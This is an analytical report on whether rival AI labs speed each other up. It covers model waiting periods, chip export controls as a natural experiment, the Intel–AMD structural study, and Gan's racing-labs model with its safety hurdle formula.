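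The group's forecasts also assume that AI already speeds up AI research considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. On that basis, they expected AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless labs deliberately slowed down.

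The same model gives much longer delays for a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out 14 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
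| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are for a waiting period that applies throughout the period of rapid progress, so its effects add up from one model to the next, whereas the training delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that even these effects are limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They ran the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

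If the estimate of two to three days is right, Anthropic's delay is a poor natural experiment for acceleration. If rivals were delayed by a quarter as much, they would reach each capability less than a day late, which no outsider could detect.

The effect on rivals' sales could last longer than the effect on research. If Anthropic launches its next model six weeks later than planned, its competitors have six more weeks to win and keep customers, even if Anthropic's research is only three days behind. Researchers may therefore learn more from the delay about prices and launch dates than about the speed of research.

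### Chip controls as an instrument

Labs choose their own pauses, so researchers may do better with an instrument, which here means an outside event that delays one lab and lets researchers measure how others respond. An instrument must meet the same three conditions as a natural delay.

Researchers might be able to use a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 to test whether American labs slow down when Chinese labs are delayed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been using such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

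The first condition may well hold. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. But the US government may grant some licences, and Chinese labs may find other chips, so researchers would first have to show that the rule had delayed releases.

The second condition is less clearly met. No lab chose the date of the rule, but officials may have acted because Chinese labs were catching up. If American labs were already reacting to that progress, a comparison of their pace before and after the rule would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of Chinese progress.

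The rule probably fails the third condition, because it can also change how many chips American labs have. A data centre that stops renting chips to a Chinese company can rent them to someone else, and all the frontier labs were short of computing power in March 2026. Suppose the rule delays Moonshot by 180 days, weaker competition slows an American lab by 18 days, and extra chips speed that lab up by 8 days. Researchers would observe a net delay of 10 days and estimate the response as 10 ÷ 180, or 0.06, when the true figure is 0.10. If the extra chips instead sped the lab up by 30 days, it would release 12 days earlier overall, and the estimate would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's releases hold American labs back.

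Even a perfect version of this instrument would measure the influence of Chinese labs, not Anthropic's. To measure Anthropic's influence, researchers would need an event that directly affects only Anthropic, such as a fire at a data centre that no other lab uses. The export controls on Fable 5 in June nearly met this condition, but they lasted only 18 days, and the government that imposed them was also deciding what other labs could release.

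### Intel without AMD

When no suitable shock exists, researchers can build a structural model, an explicit model of firms' choices that they can rerun with a competitor removed. They usually proceed in four steps:

1. Describe what each firm and customer can choose and what each of them wants.
2. Use data to estimate the unknown quantities, such as how much customers will pay for a better product.
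3. Find the choices from which no firm would gain by deviating, and check that they reproduce the actual prices, sales and rate of innovation.
4. Remove one firm, solve the model again and compare the results.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a structural model of the market for personal computer processors, nearly all of which Intel and AMD made. In the model, both companies choose their prices and how much to spend on research, while consumers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for a better, cheaper processor. Goettler and Gordon estimated consumers' preferences and the productivity of research from market data. They assumed that both firms plan ahead and that a single scale can describe a processor's quality.

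"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" found that processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster without AMD. By the definition of acceleration used for AI labs, AMD's effect on Intel was therefore negative, since progress that took a year with AMD in the market would have taken about 15 days less without it. Consumers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year without AMD, because Intel would have charged higher prices.

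This result comes from two opposing effects of competition. Intel has a reason to improve its chips because it would otherwise lose customers to AMD, but it also has to charge less, so it earns less from each improvement. Even a monopolist has a strong reason to innovate, because processors last for years and people who already own an Intel chip will buy another only if it is noticeably better. In the estimated model, the two effects of competition nearly cancel out.

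AI labs differ from Intel in that last respect. Their customers pay by the month or by the token, so a lab without competitors would keep earning money from an old model. It would have less reason to improve than Intel did, so a rival might speed up its progress.

### The racing labs

In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, weighing the safety it gains by going slowly against the better chance of winning the commercial prize by going faster. Three racing labs take 18 months to get through a period that would last 69 months under a common rule.

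Gan calculates how much safer an extra month must make the world before a lab will accept it. For racing labs this hurdle is

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of labs, here three.
- r is the rate at which labs discount the future, 0.25 percent a month.
- κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning. At 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.
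- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half.

The first term, 0.75 percent, is three times the discount rate because each lab considers only a third of the danger it creates. The second, the contest for the prize, adds 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe summed over the whole period, by about 0.083. At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs all arrive together and none can gain on the others, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the extra month. They would then devote 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research. This is so far from current practice that the 69 months should be read as an extreme case.

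The model can also be solved for other numbers of labs. With two labs, the period is 27.7 months instead of 18, so the third lab's presence accelerates each of the others by 9.7 months. With four or five labs, the period shrinks to 14.6 months.

Most of the 9.7 months comes from how Gan divides up the danger. In the baseline, the total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. With two labs, each is responsible for half of it instead of a third, so each has more reason to slow down. Gan also gives the hurdle for a version in which the danger from each lab is fixed. With two labs, that hurdle is 7.5 percent, compared with 5.0 percent in the baseline. If we interpolate between the research shares Gan reports, the two labs would take about 20 months, which reduces the third lab's effect to about two months.

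Another of Gan's calculations supports the smaller figure. If one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. By Gan's formula they also take about 20 months, so the near-halt slows them by only about two months.

The direction of the response is also uncertain. When one lab holds back slightly from the starting point, its rivals slow down if the prize is large and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals don't respond.

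None of these numbers was estimated from observed behaviour. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes the growth in computing power and the size of the prize, and fits κ to the assumed racing speed. Halving κ lengthens the three-lab race from 18 months to 29.4, so the assumed strength of competition matters more than the presence of the third lab.

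### Why the two models disagree

| | Intel and AMD | Gan's racing labs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress | Sales, at prices the firms choose | A fixed prize that favours early arrival |
| Cost of progress | Research spending | A greater risk of catastrophe |
| Main inputs | Estimates from market data | Assumptions and forecasts |
| Effect of removing a competitor | Intel improves its chips 4.2 percent faster | The other labs take 2 to 10 months longer |

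In the Intel study, a competitor drives down prices, which reduces what the winner can earn. Gan's model has no prices and ignores income from customers along the way, so a competitor can't make the prize smaller, but it does give each lab someone to beat. Research also costs Gan's labs no money, so they can't be discouraged by spending a lot for little return, as the trailing lab is in the investment model of Zhang and colleagues. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising that removing a rival slows the others down.

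Real AI labs face both sets of incentives. They compete for customers in a market where prices are falling quickly, and they may expect much larger rewards from being first to far more capable AI. Rivalry speeds them up if the second motive is strong enough. Sales data can reveal the first motive but are of little help in measuring the second. Gan shows that even knowing exactly how fast labs race would identify only the product κ × π, so researchers still couldn't tell whether the prize is large or an early arrival is especially valuable.

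A credible structural model of frontier labs would therefore need internal evidence on research budgets and expected returns, as well as prices and market shares. Researchers could fit it to data from before April 2026 and compare its predictions with what rivals did during the pauses and delays that followed. If the predictions were wrong even for a delay of a few weeks, researchers would have little reason to trust the model's predictions about a world without one of the labs.
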